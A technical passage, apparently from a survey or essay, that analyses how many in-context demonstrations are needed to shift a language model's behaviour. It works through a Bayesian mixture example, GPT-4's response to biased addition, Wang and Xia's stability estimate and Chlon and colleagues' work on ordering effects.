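Three fixed distributions, A, B and C, are enough to reproduce the effect. C is a wrong skill that fits the inputs but not the answers. The starting weights of A, B and C are 0.949, 0.001 and 0.05. Each demonstration provides 2 nats of evidence for B over A and 1.5 nats for C over A. On the final query, A gives the correct answer 40% of the time, B 90% and C 10%.

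| Demonstrations | Weight on A | Weight on C | Weight on B | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 39% |
| 3 | 16% | 77% | 7% | 20% |
| 5 | 1% | 80% | 19% | 26% |
| 8 | below 1% | 48% | 52% | 52% |
| 14 | below 1% | 4% | 96% | 87% |

In a mixture of only A and B, 5 demonstrations would put 95% of the weight on B. In the three-part mixture, the model is less accurate after 5 demonstrations than with an empty prompt. The weight on B does not reach 95% until 14 demonstrations, because C starts with fifty times the weight of B and each demonstration favours B over C by only 0.5 nats.

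Treating A and C together as the default does not solve the problem, because the combined default changes as weight shifts from A to C. The evidence each demonstration provides against it falls from about 1.8 nats for the first towards 0.5. A bound based on the minimum of 0.5 nats gives 20 demonstrations, which is enough but does not predict the drop in accuracy. The updating in this example is perfectly Bayesian, and the weight on B rises with every demonstration, so early ascent is evidence against having only two components but not necessarily against Bayes' rule.

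GPT-4 showed a similar sequence when Lin and Lee gave it sums whose answers followed a biased version of addition. The table converts their error rates into the percentage of answers that matched each rule.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary addition | Biased addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 63.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 66.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 75.6 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 83.2 |

The first two demonstrations mainly led GPT-4 to add normally, although neither showed normal addition. The biased rule overtook normal addition between 4 and 8 demonstrations. From 2 demonstrations onward, the log-odds of the biased rule against normal addition rose more and more slowly, by 1.3 nats per demonstration between 2 and 4, 0.4 between 4 and 8, and 0.05 between 8 and 16. This slowdown would occur if evidence accumulated sub-linearly with the number of demonstrations, but averaging over sums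 of unequal difficulty would also produce it.

### When two random sets agree

Another way to choose k, the number of demonstrations, is to find how many are needed before it stops mattering which ones the prompt contains. Wang and Xia (2026), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, call a model stable at k demonstrations if, with probability at least 1 − ξ, two independently drawn sets of k demonstrations give output distributions for the same query that differ by at most τ on a given measure.

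Measuring this requires many runs of the model, so Wang and Xia estimate the number from the demonstrations' inputs alone. A separate network converts each input into a list of numbers. The estimate depends on how well a random sample covers the different directions in which these lists vary:

K ≥ C · (S / margin)² · r · log(c · r / ξ).

S is the largest variation in any direction, and r is roughly the number of directions with substantial variation. The margin is the variation in the weakest direction minus the minimum that the user requires there, after a small correction for numerical stability. C and c are constants. The reasoning treats the language model as if it fitted a regularised linear regression to the demonstrations. When a sample barely covers some direction, replacing a few examples can change the fitted line considerably.

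Wang and Xia compared the estimate with the number of demonstrations at which accuracy levelled off in six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimate was 1.3 to 1.6 times the observed number for film reviews and 2.1 to 2.5 times for questions that require combining documents. After they rescaled the estimate using validation data, it was at most 1.2 times the observed number in their main comparison.

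They also measured stability directly on a smaller set of tasks, with 200 queries and 50 pairs of demonstration sets per task. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. The table gives the smallest number of demonstrations at which at least 90% of comparisons were within the tolerance.

| Task | τ | Measured threshold | Accuracy levels off | Estimate |
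|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 0.05 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 0.10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fact retrieval | 0.05 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Fact retrieval | 0.10 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Open generation | 0.05 | 32 | 28 | 32 |
| Open generation | 0.10 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

This agreement is less convincing than it looks. The formula does not contain τ, so the user has to set the required minimum separately for each tolerance. Wang and Xia recommend choosing it on validation data, possibly guided by the direct stability measurement, in which case the match would not be an independent prediction. The point where accuracy levels off should not depend on τ either, yet it changes with τ in every task. Wang and Xia also report an experiment in which a higher required minimum lowered the estimate from about 95 to 25, although the formula implies that it should rise. The measured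 thresholds are more useful than the estimate because they come from the models' outputs.

Even a correct stability threshold doesn't measure how many demonstrations shift behaviour, because the smallest stable number can come before the shift has begun. With λ = 0.001, any two of the early riser's answers leave the model's yes-rate between 0.10 and 0.16, so all sets of two agree closely, but only because the model has hardly moved. With three answers, a set of three yeses raises the rate to 0.44, while a set with one no leaves it at 0.11, and about 40% of random pairs of sets differ by more than a τ of 0.05. Agreement returns only once nearly every set has moved the model to B.

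The criterion fails for the pair with yes-rates of 0.4 and 0.6 because the divergence between A and B is only 0.02. At a τ of 0.05, a prompt counts as agreeing whether it leaves the model at A or moves it all the way to B.

The estimate also omits the two quantities that determine the shift in the mixture model. It uses only the inputs, so swapping all the labels would not change it, even though models need many more demonstrations to adopt flipped labels. It also leaves out the prior weight. If two demonstration sets each bring the yes-rate within 0.05 of the target, their rates are within 0.10 of each other, but two sets can also give identical rates that are far from the target. Wang and Xia themselves note that a model may be stable and wrong.

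### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order affects the predictions of language models, but argue that the important question is how much accuracy this costs. They measure the cost by log-loss. For a fixed set of examples, they prove that

average gap over single orderings = gap of the averaged prediction + cost of using one ordering.

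Each gap is a KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction. Suppose the Bayesian probability of yes is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 with the examples in one order and 0.8 in the other. The averaged prediction is 0.7, so its gap is zero, while the gaps for the two individual orderings average 0.025 nats.

Chlon and colleagues measured these gaps in Qwen2.5 models that predicted the next symbol in random sequences. After 256 binary symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was 0.020 bits, and its predictions were off by about 4 percentage points on average. When they averaged its predictions over orderings, the gap fell to about 0.002 bits, although they measured that divergence in the opposite direction. Simple counting gives nearly the same predictions as Bayes' rule after so many symbols, so short sequences provide stronger evidence. After four symbols, the averaged predictions were 0.13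 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies.

They also traced the effect of order to how transformers represent position. When they restarted the position numbering within each demonstration, the variance between orderings fell by a factor of 21, but the predictions became slightly worse. Small transformers they trained without position information gave the same prediction for every ordering.

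How much the order of the material in a prompt affects a model's predictions depends on the task. On 1,200 exam questions with eight demonstrations each, the probability of the correct answer varied across orderings of the demonstrations with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. When Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from several pieces of evidence, averaging over orderings of the evidence improved its log-loss by 0.10 nats per token, about ten times the improvement for Llama-3.1-8B.

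These results make it reasonable to use the mixture model to forecast an average curve, even if no single prompt follows it exactly. They do not test such a forecast for a rare behaviour, because the Qwen models only had to estimate frequencies, not abandon a strong default. Averaging over orderings also does not remove the variation between different sets of demonstrations, which the failure probability δ includes.

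A forecast of the average is much weaker than a guarantee for one prompt. If the average weight left on A is 0.05, every prompt may be that close to the target, or one prompt in twenty may not have shifted at all. By Markov's inequality, an average of at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 is enough to ensure that at least 95% of prompts leave no more than 0.05 on A. With λ = 0.001 and 1 nat per demonstration, the exact formula gives 13 demonstrations for that average, compared with 10 for an average of 0.05. A real network may never get that low. The small arithmetic transformers of Tong and colleagues were still slightly above 0.0025 after 64 informative demonstrations.
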